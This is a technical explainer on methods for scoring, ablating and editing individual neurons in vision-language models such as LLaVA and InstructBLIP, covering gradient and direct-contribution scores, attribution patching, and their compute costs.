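Suppose that "doughnut" has the row (2, 1, −1) and "car" has the row (−1, 3, 1). The toy neuron with column (0.3, 0, −0.2) has a dot product of 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8 with "doughnut", so at an activation of 2 it adds 1.6 to that word's score. Here it is as neuron F, next to two other invented neurons:

| Neuron | Activation | Column | Added to "doughnut" | Added to "car" |
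|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | (0.3, 0, −0.2) | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| G | 10 | (0.1, 0, 0.2) | 0 | 1.0 |
| H | 4 | (−0.4, 0.3, 0) | −2.0 | 5.2 |

Neuron G has the highest activation and F the lowest, but F contributes most to "doughnut", while G contributes nothing and H has a negative contribution. A contribution score is always specific to one output token, so the same neuron can rank high for one word and low for another.

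Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a neuron can add a lot to one word's score without changing that word's probability. Neuron F raises "doughnut" by 2.6 relative to "car", which multiplies the odds between the two words by about 13. A neuron that added 1.6 to every word would tie with F in a ranking for "doughnut" but change no probabilities. Subtracting the neuron's average contribution over the vocabulary, or its contribution to a rival word, removes any amount it adds equally to every word.

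### Gradients through a frozen text model

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann and colleagues connect GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text, so neither had learned to match images with text, unlike the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons, and its weights stay fixed. A single linear layer, trained on pairs of images and captions, turns BEIT's output into 196 image tokens.

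The team first checked whether the linear layer translates images into words. For 1,000 COCO photographs, they found the words in GPT-J's vocabulary nearest to the image tokens and used CLIPScore to rate how well those words matched the picture. The words scored 19.17 on average, about the same as words found in the same way from random vectors (19.22) and well below the nouns that people had used to describe the photographs (27.89). GPT-J can write captions from the image tokens, so they evidently carry information about the picture, but not in the form of nearby words. The team concluded that the translation into words happens inside GPT-J.

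To find the neurons responsible, they scored each one by multiplying its value by a gradient:

$$g_{k,c} = Z^k_p\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z^k_p}$$

Here $Z^k_p$ is the value of neuron $k$ at image patch $p$ before the activation function, and $y^c$ is the score of the word $c$ that the model is about to write. The gradient is the rate at which $y^c$ changes with the neuron's value. Multiplying the gradient by the value estimates how much $y^c$ would drop if the value were zero. For example, a neuron with a value of 4 and a gradient of 0.3 has an estimated contribution of 1.2. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons.

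The estimate assumes that a neuron's effect stays proportional to its value down to zero, and Schwettmann and colleagues call it a rough heuristic. Suppose a word's score rises one-for-one with a neuron's value until the value reaches 2, then stays flat. At a value of 4 the gradient is zero, so the neuron scores zero, although silencing it would lower the word's score by 2. Integrated gradients, a related method, averages the gradient over the range from zero to the neuron's value. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 4 gives the correct effect of 2, but the method needs several backward passes.

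Next, to interpret the high-scoring neurons, the team multiplied each neuron's column by the unembedding matrix and listed the ten words it promotes most. Neuron 2019 in layer 14, which responds to horses in pictures, promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". For each photograph, the team took the 100 neurons with the highest scores for the first noun in the caption. They kept a neuron only if at least seven of its ten words were English dictionary words of three or more letters, which removed half of the neurons.

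The remaining words matched the photographs nearly as well as GPT-J's own captions did, with a CLIPScore of 23.43 against 23.62. Pairing photographs with the words of neurons from other photographs gave a score of 21.74. BERTScore, which compares two texts, was used to compare the words with human captions and gave 0.385 for the real pairs and 0.363 for the shuffled ones. The neurons' words match the pictures better than chance, but random pairs still get most of each score.

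The high-scoring neurons also respond to the part of the picture that shows the object. The team arranged each neuron's activations on the 196 patches as a 14 × 14 map, kept the top 5%, and compared that area with human-drawn outlines of the objects. In all 12 categories tested, the areas for high-scoring neurons covered the object better than those for random neurons from the same layers.

**Ablation.** The final experiment silenced neurons in order of their score and measured the probability of the word $c$. Silencing 6,400 neurons, about 1.4% of the network, reduced that probability by 80% on average, while silencing up to 6,400 random neurons from the same layers left it largely unchanged. This is good evidence that the score finds neurons the caption depends on. It does not establish that these neurons are specific to images, because a neuron that promotes "horses" might also do so when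 the model predicts the word from text alone. Repeating the ablation on text without images would test this.

### Reading the contribution at the last token

Pan and colleagues replaced the gradient with the direct contribution $s_t$. They derived it by following the last token, from which the model predicts the next word, through the network. If $x^0$ is the vector at the start and $b^l$ is what attention adds in layer $l$, the vector after the last layer is

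$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(b^l + \sum_n h_n^l\,c_n^l\Big)$$

Multiplying by the unembedding row of token $t$ splits that token's score into separate parts:

$$u_t \cdot x^L = u_t \cdot x^0 + \sum_{l} u_t \cdot b^l + \sum_{l}\sum_{n} h_n^l\,(u_t \cdot c_n^l)$$

The last term contains one number for every neuron in the network, its contribution score. Calculating this score takes only the activations from an ordinary forward pass and two fixed matrices. Pan and colleagues computed it for each noun in the model's caption, ranked the neurons from all layers together, and called the highest-scoring ones multimodal.

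The equation is exact only if one ignores normalisation, and using the last term alone leaves out several other things:

- **Attention.** The score sets aside the terms $u_t \cdot b^l$, although attention is what brings information from the image tokens to the last token.
- **Other positions.** A neuron that reads a doughnut on an image token gets no credit for what it does there, because the score uses only its activation at the last token.
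- **Later layers.** Suppose that neuron F fires only because a neuron in an earlier layer added the vector that F responds to. Silencing the earlier neuron would cost "doughnut" 1.6, but its own score may be zero.
- **Normalisation.** The model rescales the final vector before the unembedding. The rescaling divides all contributions to one prediction by the same number, which leaves their order intact, but Llama-family models also multiply each position in the vector by its own learned factor, which can change the order.

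In the gated blocks of Llama-family models, the contributions add up to the block's output only if $h$ is the activation after the extra multiplication. The formula in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* uses the value before it, so a neuron that lowers a word's score can appear to raise it.

The two methods also find neurons in different places. Most of Schwettmann and colleagues' top neurons were between layers 5 and 10 of GPT-J's 28, whereas Pan and colleagues' neurons were mostly in the higher layers. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes the GPT-J neurons as lying in the deeper layers, but they are deep only compared with the very first layers. The models differ, and so do the effects each score can detect. The gradient score measures a neuron's effect from an image token, which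 must happen early enough for attention to carry it to the last token. The direct score counts only what reaches the output without further processing, which favours layers near the end.

### Four tests of the selected neurons

Pan and colleagues tested their method on three vision-language models, a 13B version of LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, using 1,000 captioned photographs from the SBU collection. They compared the neurons it found with those selected by Schwettmann and colleagues' gradient score and, for some tests, with the most active neurons at the last token. The gradient score gives each neuron one number per image patch, so they used each neuron's highest number.

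**Sensitivity.** The first test compares the noun in the caption with the ten words that each selected neuron promotes. The scores are BERTScores, averaged over the top ten neurons for each noun:

| Model | Most active neurons | Gradient score | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.236 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.626 | 0.339 | 0.726 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.360 | 0.620 | 0.730 |

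The direct contribution scores best in every model, but the test is biased towards it. The method selects neurons partly because their columns point towards the noun's unembedding row, and the test then checks which words those columns point towards. A neuron with a high contribution to "church" is therefore almost certain to have "church" among its words. The gradient score doesn't have this advantage, because a neuron can affect "church" through later layers without promoting any related word itself.

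**Position invariance.** If a neuron responds to what the picture shows, the order of the image tokens should not matter. To test this, the team shuffled the image tokens before they entered the language model, selected the top neurons again, and calculated the share that stayed in the selection. In all three models, the share was higher for neurons selected with the team's score than for those selected with the gradient score. The averages include only nouns that appeared in the caption both before and after shuffling, so they leave out cases where shuffling made the model stop mentioning the object. Shuffling is also a mild disturbance, because the encoder has already processed the patches together and each token's content stays the same.

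**Invariance across images.** The next test took five photographs of the same thing, such as a dog, and counted the neurons that ranked in the top 100 for all five. With the contribution score, the shared fraction of the top 100 was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in the other two models. With the gradient score, it was mainly under 10% in LLaVA, under 30% in InstructBLIP and under 20% in mPLUG-Owl2. Five random selections of 100 neurons would have practically none in common. Part of the overlap comes from the word rather than the pictures, because the factor $c \cdot u_t$ is the same every time the model writes "dog" and only the activations can differ between photographs.

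**Specificity.** In the last test, the team took the top neuron for each image and compared its average contribution to related words with its contribution to random ones. With one word of each kind per neuron, LLaVA averaged 3.549 for related words and 0.018 for random ones, InstructBLIP averaged 2.504 and 0.005, and mPLUG-Owl2 averaged 1.949 and 0.002. However, "related" here means the words that the neuron itself promotes most, so related words would have scored higher for almost any neuron. In every model, the figures for 50 words are also one fifth of those for ten words, for both related and random words. This would happen if the calculation added up ten words both times but divided by 50 in the second case.

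Comparing words from a single picture is more telling. LLaVA captioned a picture of a hotel lobby with a reception desk, a plant and a mural of angels. The team took the top neuron for each of eight nouns in the caption and calculated that neuron's score for all eight nouns. On a scale from 0 to 1, each neuron scored between 0.14 and 1.00 for its own noun and at most 0.03 for any other.

The team also added random noise to the columns of the five top neurons for "sky", which removed the sky from LLaVA's description of a tree. Noise in the neurons for "leaves" removed the word "leaves", but the new caption included unrelated place names. Noise in the neurons for "tree" or "branches" produced gibberish, while noise in five random neurons changed nothing. The gibberish suggests that some of these neurons do more than promote one noun.

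Deliberate changes worked better than noise. The team adjusted the columns of the top five neurons for "cat" to promote "monkey" instead, penalizing large changes. LLaVA then described a white cat in a tree as "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". An edit calculated from one photograph to replace "bird" with "horse" also worked on another photograph of a bird, and it left the description of a river unchanged. These are single examples. They show that the neurons influence which noun the model writes when it describes a picture, but not what the edited model would write if the bird were mentioned only in text.

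*Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* presents NAM, another attribution score designed for these models. Its reported properties include semantic sensitivity and invariance across modalities, and it is also the basis for an editing method.

### Scoring neurons through attention heads and paths

A neuron can make a large direct contribution to an answer without carrying any evidence from the image. For example, a neuron might add 3 to the score of "yes" whenever the prompt is a question, whatever the picture shows. Wang and colleagues designed their method, HONES, to filter out such neurons by checking whether each contribution depends on the attention heads that a task needs. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention step, each of which gathers information from other tokens in its own way.

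HONES works in three stages:

1. Find the heads that matter. For each head, replace its output with the average output of the other heads in the same layer and measure how far performance on the task falls. The heads with the largest falls are the critical ones.
2. Calculate each neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer. When the answer has several tokens, HONES adds up their unembedding rows and rescales the sum to a length of 1. For captions, rare words count for more than common ones.
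3. Replace each critical head in turn and calculate the contributions again. A neuron's score is the average drop in its contribution, with the more important heads weighted more heavily. If the contribution rises, the drop counts as zero.

For example, a neuron might normally contribute 1.6 to the answer. Its contribution falls to 0.4 when the first critical head is replaced and rises to 1.8 when the second is replaced. If the heads have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the neuron scores 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.9, since a rise counts as zero. The neuron that always adds 3 to "yes" scores zero because neither replacement changes its contribution.

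The HONES score includes the effect of attention heads on later neurons, but not the effect of neurons on later heads. Replacing a head in layer 20 cannot change a neuron in layer 10, because the model has already computed that neuron's activation. A neuron in a layer before the first critical head always scores zero, even if it supplies the information that the head passes on. HONES also uses the direct contribution, so it still misses a neuron's effects through later layers.

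Wang and colleagues tested HONES on LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B with four tasks: answering questions about images, reading text in images, writing captions, and matching images with texts. All four tasks use the same photographs and differ only in the instruction, and the photographs used to find the neurons do not appear in the test. In every task and both models, masking the neurons that HONES selected hurt performance more than masking those selected by earlier ranking methods. Neurons shared between tasks mattered more than those specific to one task, especially when they were also important for answering questions about images. Every task combines an image with text, so the selected neurons are specific to tasks, not to modalities. The same procedure could be used to search for visual neurons if one of the tasks used only text.

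*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which is about making a model forget chosen facts, argues that scoring neurons one at a time misses the flow of information from layer to layer that connects the modalities. As a result, a model may forget a fact when the question comes with an image but still give it when the question is in text, or the reverse. The paper instead scores whole paths of neurons through the layers. In the example of neuron F and the earlier neuron that sets it off, the path would get credit for the 1.6, whereas separate direct scores would give all of it to F. Pan and colleagues list the same gap as a limitation of their own work, which considered only single neurons and not how several act together.

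### One fact, three ways of asking

*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* applies the direct contribution score to the question of whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each modality. Fu and colleagues started from a collection of facts about people and things shown in images. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to write three versions of each question:

| Version | Image | Wording of the question |
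|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | Names the person or thing |
| Image | Yes | Refers to "the person in the image" or similar |
| Both | Yes | Names the person or thing |

They then compared the top-ranked neurons for each version. In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the text and image sets was only 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The image set and the set for both cues overlapped by about 0.93. The text neurons were concentrated in deeper layers, while those for the other two versions were in shallower layers. Fu and colleagues concluded that the model stores knowledge in separate pathways for each modality, and that including an image in the prompt shifts retrieval to the visual pathway.

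An overlap of 0.022 is small, but it is more than chance would produce. InstructBLIP's backbone is a 7B Vicuna with 352,256 neurons. If overlap means the share of one set that also belongs to the other, two random sets of 1,000 would be expected to share 1,000 × 1,000 / 352,256 = 2.8 neurons, or about 0.3%. The reported overlap is 22 neurons, nearly eight times as many. For the top 50, the expected overlap is 0.014%, and the reported 1.8% is more than 100 times that. If overlap instead means the shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either set, the expected values are half as large and the ratios are about twice as high. The text and image sets are almost separate, but a small group of neurons contributes strongly under both.

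Chance is also a weak baseline, because two sets of important neurons for the same fact should overlap far more than random sets. A better baseline would be the overlap between the top neurons for two text questions with the same meaning but different wording. If that overlap were only 0.1, an overlap of 0.02 between text and image would look much less remarkable. Wording matters here because the text question names the person and the image question does not, so comparing them mixes a difference in wording with a difference in modality. The third version helps separate the two. It names the person, yet its neurons are nearly the same as those for the image question, so the missing name cannot explain much of the gap.

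Two other explanations still need to be ruled out. The first is that any image would have the same effect. InstructBLIP places 32 image tokens in the prompt, and their presence alone might change which neurons are active at the last token. Asking the text question with a blank or unrelated image would test this. If the neurons for that prompt resembled the image set, the image set would reflect the presence of image tokens rather than the use of visual knowledge.

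The second concerns the token being scored. For the same output token, the factor $c \cdot u_t$ is identical in all three versions, and only the activations can differ. Pan and colleagues found that more than 40% of InstructBLIP's top 100 neurons for a noun were usually the same across five different photographs. By comparison, the 2% overlap between text and image is strikingly low. It would be less surprising if the model began its answers differently, for example with "The" in one case and a name in the other, since the scores would then be for different tokens. A repeat of the experiment should score the same answer token in all three versions.

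The overlap between the text and image sets also varies between models. It was around 0.3 in Qwen-VL, more than ten times as high as in InstructBLIP, while Fu and colleagues describe it as remarkably low in LLaVA. In both Qwen-VL and LLaVA, the important neurons were mostly in the deeper layers for all three versions, so the shift towards shallower layers may be specific to InstructBLIP. Fu and colleagues attribute the shift to the component that compresses each image before it reaches the backbone.

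### Editing the text and image neurons separately

If a model stores a fact in both image neurons and text neurons, editing only one set should leave the other out of date. Fu and colleagues use the term "editing decoupling failure" for cases where an edited model gives the new answer when it gets the image with the question but the old answer when it gets only text. Their method, DECODE, edits both sets. It learns a small change to each selected neuron's column, one set at a time, using image questions for the image neurons and text questions for the text neurons. The training rewards the new answer and penalises large changes in the model's output probabilities.

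They compared DECODE with four other approaches. Fine-tuning updates the model's weights by training on the new facts. SERAC stores the edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide when a question concerns one of them. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few demonstrations of the edit in the prompt. FiNE edits single neurons chosen by their contribution to the output. The next table shows how often the edited model gave exactly the new answer. It also shows locality, which measures how similar the model's outputs on unrelated questions are before and after the edit, averaged over the values for text and for images with text.

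| Model | Method | New answer, text only (%) | New answer, image and text (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 99.4 | 26.5 |
| | SERAC | 28.1 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| | IKE | 10.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| | FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 | 44.5 |
| | DECODE | 96.3 | 91.7 | 45.8 |
| LLaVA | Fine-tuning | 99.7 | 100.0 | 20.7 |
| | SERAC | 26.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| | IKE | 36.5 | 13.1 | 23.6 |
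| | FiNE | 92.7 | 97.0 | 31.0 |
| | DECODE | 94.5 | 91.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen-VL | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 98.8 | 3.9 |
| | SERAC | 27.8 | 99.8 | 97.1 |
| | IKE | 84.7 | 25.2 | 58.2 |
| | FiNE | 79.8 | 92.3 | 18.5 |
| | DECODE | 92.7 | 97.6 | 81.2 |

DECODE has the best average over all measures in each model. IKE scores low partly because answers must match exactly, and a looser matching rule raises its score on InstructBLIP's text questions from 10.8% to 66.1%. DECODE is meant to fix edits that work with images but fail to carry over to text. This failure occurs with SERAC, which gets fewer than three in ten text questions right, and with FiNE in InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. In LLaVA, however, FiNE's edits work nearly as well with text as with images, even though LLaVA's text and image neurons overlap very little. Qwen-VL has more overlap than LLaVA but a larger gap between FiNE's image and text results.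 Low overlap between the top text and image neurons is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit will transfer.

The results after each stage of DECODE support the same conclusion. In InstructBLIP, whose image and text neuron sets share about 2% of their neurons, Fu and colleagues first edited only the image neurons, using only image questions. The model then gave the new answer to 86.7% of the text questions, and adding the text stage raised this to 96.3%. LLaVA gave the new answer to 63.9% of the text questions after an edit to the image neurons alone, and to only 65.9% after an edit to the text neurons alone. Making both edits, in either order, raised this above 93%.

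Editing "image neurons" can change answers to text questions because a neuron outside the top 1,000 for text may still be active there, and its new column then affects the output. A fixed-rank cut-off selects the neurons that contribute most, but many others contribute a little. The order of the stages also made a difference, which it should not if the two sets worked independently. In InstructBLIP, editing the text neurons first and the image neurons second gave 86.8% on text questions and 84.0% on questions with an image. Editing the image neurons alone gave 86.7% and 84.0%, so the earlier text edit had little or no lasting effect on accuracy.

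## What a search over all neurons costs

Scoring one neuron takes few operations, but a search repeats them for every neuron, token and sample. The estimates in this section are based on the search by Xu and colleagues, which covered 352,256 neurons in LLaVA 1.5 7B and 23,000 image-text pairs. They assume 700 tokens per pair (576 from the image and the rest from the text and template), two bytes per stored activation, and a machine that runs 20 forward passes a second.

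### What to store

Each pair produces 352,256 × 700 = 247 million activations, or about 0.5 GB. The full set produces 5.7 trillion, or 11 TB. Most searches can keep far less:

| What the researcher keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Every activation | 11 TB |
| Two summaries per neuron and pair, one for each modality | 32 GB |
| Every token's activation in each neuron's 50 strongest pairs | 25 GB |
| The identity and peak activation of those 50 pairs | 141 MB |
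| Running sums for each neuron and modality | 17 MB |

Memory can also run out during the search. Storing every layer's activations for a batch of 16 pairs takes 8 GB, or 500 MB per pair. Reducing each layer's activations as soon as the model computes them takes about 15 MB per pair.

### Streaming statistics

A streaming method updates its statistics as each activation arrives, then discards the activation. For the mean and variance, the program needs only the count $n$, the sum $S_1$ and the sum of squares $S_2$:

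$$\text{mean} = \frac{S_1}{n} \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{S_2 - S_1^2/n}{n-1}$$

Activations of 1, 3 and 8 give $n = 3$, $S_1 = 12$ and $S_2 = 74$, so the mean is 4 and the variance is (74 − 48)/2 = 13. The sums must be stored at higher precision than the activations. In the common two-byte format, the gap between neighbouring numbers is 0.25 once a sum reaches 256, so adding 0.1 has no effect. If a neuron outputs 0.1 on every token, its sum would stop growing at 256 after a few thousand tokens, while the search includes 13 million image tokens.

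To find the samples that activate each neuron most strongly, the program keeps the neuron's 50 highest peak activations in a heap, a list arranged so that the smallest value is always at the top. It compares each new sample's peak activation with that value and replaces it if the new one is larger. If the samples arrive in random order, the $n$th sample enters the heap with probability 50/$n$ for $n$ > 50. Over 23,000 samples, about 357 therefore enter each neuron's heap.

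Saving the token activations of every sample that enters a list would write about 176 GB to disk, seven times what the researcher ends up keeping. To avoid this, the program records only the samples' identities in the first pass, then runs the model again to collect the token activations. The average pair is on the lists of 766 neurons, so the second pass has to include nearly every pair, but at 20 pairs a second it takes 19 minutes.

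Running sums cannot give a percentile, such as the 99th percentile that some researchers use as a neuron's threshold. A histogram with 200 bins per modality takes 564 MB for the whole network, but it needs a range chosen in advance. One very large activation on a start token can stretch that range so far that nearly all ordinary values fall into one bin. A quantile sketch solves this by merging neighbouring values as the data arrive, which keeps the error in a percentile within a chosen limit. Keeping 1,000 random activations per neuron is simpler and takes 0.7 GB, but the 99th percentile then depends on about ten values.

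Discarding the raw activations makes some choices permanent. The researcher cannot work out how many activations were above 2 from a count of those above zero, or remove template tokens from a total that included them. The 32 GB of summaries would still preserve the separate difference for each pair that the sign-flipping test needs. Keeping only the 50 strongest samples loses each neuron's medium activations. A good compromise is to keep every activation for 500 randomly chosen pairs, which takes about 250 GB and lets the researcher try other thresholds without running the model again.

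### Computation for each method

Suppose a researcher scores neurons on 1,000 samples, using ten output tokens per sample for the methods that explain an output. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes.

| Method | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Activation score | 1,000 forward passes | 50 seconds |
| Direct contribution | 1,000 forward passes and 14 trillion multiplications | About 50 seconds |
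| Gradient score | 1,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes | 18 minutes |
| Ablating each neuron separately | 352 million forward passes | 204 days |

Computing the direct contributions of all 352,256 neurons to one output token takes one dot product per neuron, between the neuron's column and the token's unembedding row. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so this takes 352,256 × 4,096 = 1.4 billion multiplications, or about 0.03% of the work in a forward pass over 700 tokens.

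Pan and colleagues write the scores as one matrix per layer, with a row for each neuron and a column for each word in the vocabulary. With 32,000 words, the matrices for all layers hold 11 billion entries, or 23 GB, for a single prediction. Explaining one word requires only that word's column from each matrix. To list the words that each neuron promotes, a researcher can calculate the dot products once, since they do not depend on the input, and keep the ten highest for each neuron.

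Measured times are longer than this arithmetic suggests. Wang and colleagues timed HONES, their method based on attention heads, against a gradient-based method and against group patching, which changes the activations of many neurons together. They ran all three on an older GPU, the V100, using questions about images. They also masked the top 1% of neurons that each method selected and measured how far accuracy fell, relative to the undamaged model:

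| Method | LLaVA 1.5 7B: seconds per example | LLaVA 1.5 7B: fall in accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: seconds per example | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONES | 8.3 | 27.3% | 10.2 | 36.5% |
| Gradient-based | 46.5 | 20.8% | 53.8 | 24.5% |
| Group patching | 82.4 | 18.0% | 106.2 | 20.1% |

For LLaVA, HONES uses one ordinary run and one run for each of 30 critical heads, so 8.3 seconds is about a quarter of a second per run. The figure probably leaves out the search for those heads, which replaces each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn and would take over four minutes per example at the same speed. The 352 million ablations in the earlier table would take nearly three years at this speed.

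### Screening before ablation

Researchers usually score all the neurons with a method that takes little compute, then ablate only those that rank highest. If they keep 1% of LLaVA's neurons, ablating each of the 3,523 on 1,000 samples takes 3.5 million forward passes, or two days. Testing these neurons on 100 samples first takes five hours and lets researchers drop the weakest before the full test.

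Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, recommend this procedure and point out that wrongly ranking a neuron low is a much worse error than wrongly ranking it high. Ablation exposes a neuron that the screen ranked too high, at the expense of one wasted round, but a neuron ranked too low is never ablated. The screen should therefore let through many more neurons than the researcher expects to keep.

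An activation score that takes little compute can be a poor screen. In Wang and colleagues' test on LLaVA, masking the neurons with the highest mean activation reduced accuracy on questions about images by 6.8%, compared with 20.8% for the gradient-based selection. On Qwen2.5-VL the difference was much smaller, at 22.1% and 24.5%. A screen that works on one model may therefore not work on another.

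A researcher can also ablate neurons in groups. Dividing LLaVA's neurons into blocks of 64 gives 5,504 blocks, so a first round takes 5,504 forward passes per sample instead of 352,256. The researcher then tests individual neurons only in the blocks with large effects. This can miss neurons whose effects cancel out within a block. Kramár and colleagues also tried random subsets. Each run patches a different subset, and a neuron's estimated effect is the average result of the runs that include it minus the average of those that do not. Every run then helps estimate every neuron's effect, as long as the effects roughly add up.

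### Attribution patching

Activation patching is a general form of ablation. It replaces a neuron's activation with the value from a contrasting input, such as a different image, and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient:

$$\hat{I} = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on the original input, $a'$ is the replacement, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the output measure, such as a word's score. If $a$ is 4, $a'$ is 1 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated change is −0.9. When $a'$ is zero, the estimate is the negative of Schwettmann and colleagues' gradient score.

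Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each neuron at every token position. Kramár and colleagues calculate that measuring these effects exactly would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model.

The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line between $a$ and $a'$. *AtP* describes two situations in which it misses important components:

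- **Saturation.** As with the gradient score, the estimate is near zero where the response is flat. This happens often in attention, where softmax can give one token nearly all the weight. Kramár and colleagues correct it by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. The correction costs less than two forward passes.
- **Cancellation.** Suppose a neuron raises a word's score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is zero. The remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. For a 32-layer model it takes 32 extra backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

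In Pythia-12B, a text model, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that the plain estimate had missed. The benefit was smaller when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the particular input. They also took the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that effects of +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half don't average to zero.

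The size of the error varies a lot. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in the exact patching effects and were about twice as large on average. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the average error on the five most important components, mostly attention heads, as a share of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, this error was 20% for a task about who received an object and 53% for recalling facts.

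Most of that error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the activation function of the patched neuron. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, with almost no correlation between the two. Their correction therefore uses an extra backward pass to estimate the network's curvature. It reduced the error on the object task in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 8%, but reduced the error on recalling facts only from 53% to 51%.

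The correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% for neurons read before the activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons read after it, where the estimate was already close to linear. Schwettmann and colleagues used the value before the function, so their scores were probably more exposed to this error. Kramár and colleagues use the value after it for this reason. The choice makes no difference to exact patching.

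Zhang and Wang also calculate a reliability score to identify which estimates need correcting. On one task in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score's definition includes the same curvature term as the correction, so calculating it exactly for every component takes most of the computation needed to correct them all. For a single neuron, exact patching takes one forward pass, which is less computation than the correction.

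### Correcting many estimates with a few exact ones

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observe that on a single prompt many of the estimates are wrong in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small, representative sample of neurons exactly and calculates the median error. It adds this median to every unchecked estimate, then uses the remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

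On Gemma-2-9B, a text model with 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP with 256 exact measurements per layer had an average error 17% to 26% lower than checking only the largest estimates for the same amount of time. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the largest estimates instead, the result was worse in eight of nine settings.

They also measured how long each method took to bring the total error below 1% of the total effect:

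| Task | Guided-AP: error | Guided-AP: seconds per layer | Checks of the largest estimates needed for 1% | Seconds per layer for those checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received an object | 0.94% | 2.08 | 2,416 | 16.37 |
| Recalling facts | 1.20% | 1.30 | 5,664 | 21.84 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.71% | 1.25 | 32 | 0.43 |

Guided-AP was almost eight times faster on the first task but missed the target on the second. On the third, 32 checks were enough without Guided-AP. The saving depends on how widely the behaviour is spread among neurons, which a researcher usually doesn't know beforehand. Making the same 256 measurements per layer in LLaVA would take 8,192 forward passes per sample, so 1,000 samples would take just under five days at 20 passes a second.

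Reusing corrections across prompts is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues calculated each attention head's average error on some prompts and used it to correct the head's average effect on others. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on recalling facts, but increased it by 52% on the object task in Qwen2.5-7B.

All of these tests used text models. An image and a plain grey replacement can produce very different activations, so the straight-line assumption may be less accurate for images. A researcher can check this by ablating 1,000 random neurons, one at a time, on 20 images and comparing the results with the estimates. That takes 20,000 forward passes, or 17 minutes.

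### How many samples a ranking needs

All of the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, which varies widely between studies. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 photographs, Wang and colleagues used 7,000 to find their neurons, and Xu and colleagues used 23,000. Zhang and Wang found that their estimates of how much the correction helped settled after 10 to 15 prompts, but those estimates are averages over many components, so random errors partly cancel. Ranking individual neurons may take more prompts, because each neuron's score keeps its own error.

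Suppose one neuron fires on 10% of all images and another on 11%. In a sample of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the two neurons rank in the wrong order about 23% of the time (treating their errors as independent). With 23,000 images, the chance falls to about 0.02%. Halving a standard error takes four times as many images, so neurons close to a threshold keep crossing it as images are added, long after the top of the ranking has stopped changing.

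The simplest way to check whether the probing set is large enough is to split it in half, score the neurons on each half, and measure how many of the top 1% the two rankings share. If the overlap is low, the set is too small, and the researcher can double it until the overlap stops rising.

Neurons for rare concepts take many more samples to find. If 1 in 1,000 images shows an accordion, a probing set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of including none, and an accordion neuron would then seem inactive. A set of 23,000 images would include about 23 with accordions. Xu and colleagues label a neuron from its 50 strongest samples, so more than half of the samples used to label this neuron would not show an accordion. A 95% chance of including at least 50 accordion images takes about 62,000 images.

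Adding images of the rare concept takes less computation. The researcher can search a large collection for captions with the word "accordion" and add the matching images. These should stay in a separate group, because mixing them in would distort the estimate of how often a neuron fires on ordinary images. This method works only for concepts the researcher has thought of.

### Explaining neurons with a language model

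Explaining a neuron in words usually takes more compute than scoring it, because the explanation comes from a much larger model than the one under study. Xu and colleagues explained 800 randomly chosen neurons from each of the visual, text and multimodal groups, a total of 2,400, or 0.7% of the neurons in the network.

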